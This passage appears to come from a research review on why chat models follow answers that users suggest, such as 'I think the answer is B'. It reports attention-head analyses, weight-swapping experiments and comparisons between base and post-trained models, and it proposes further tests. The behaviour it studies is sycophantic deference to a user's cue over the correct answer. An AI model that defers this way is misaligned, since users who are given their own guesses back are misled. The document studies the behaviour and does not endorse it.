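Showing when a model learned to follow a user's cues requires comparing it with earlier versions. Gupta and colleagues did this for simple cues such as "I think the answer is B". In three chat models, eight attention heads accounted for 69% to 92% of the answers that such cues changed. In the most important heads, the team then restored the base models' versions of the weights that control which tokens a head attends to and what information it passes on. The chat models followed the cues about as often as before, so post-training hadn't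 built this behaviour into those weights.

Most of the base models tested followed the cues in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly even without a cue. About 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, were enough to make a Llama base model follow cues in chat format as often as a fully instruction-tuned version. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved each version's sensitivity to a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's.

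Nguyen and colleagues found that chat models defer more than their base versions, but this result may also depend on format. When Gupta and colleagues tested both versions in plain text, four of six models were less likely to follow a cue after post-training, and only one was more likely.

These results suggest that models learn to follow a suggested answer in pretraining, and that post-training changes when they do so and how strongly. They provide little evidence about authority, because the cues named an answer without giving anyone's credentials. Repeating the tests at each stage of training, with the answer attributed to either a physician or a student, would show when models begin to treat the two differently. Researchers would still have to change the training text and train again to find out which text causes that difference.
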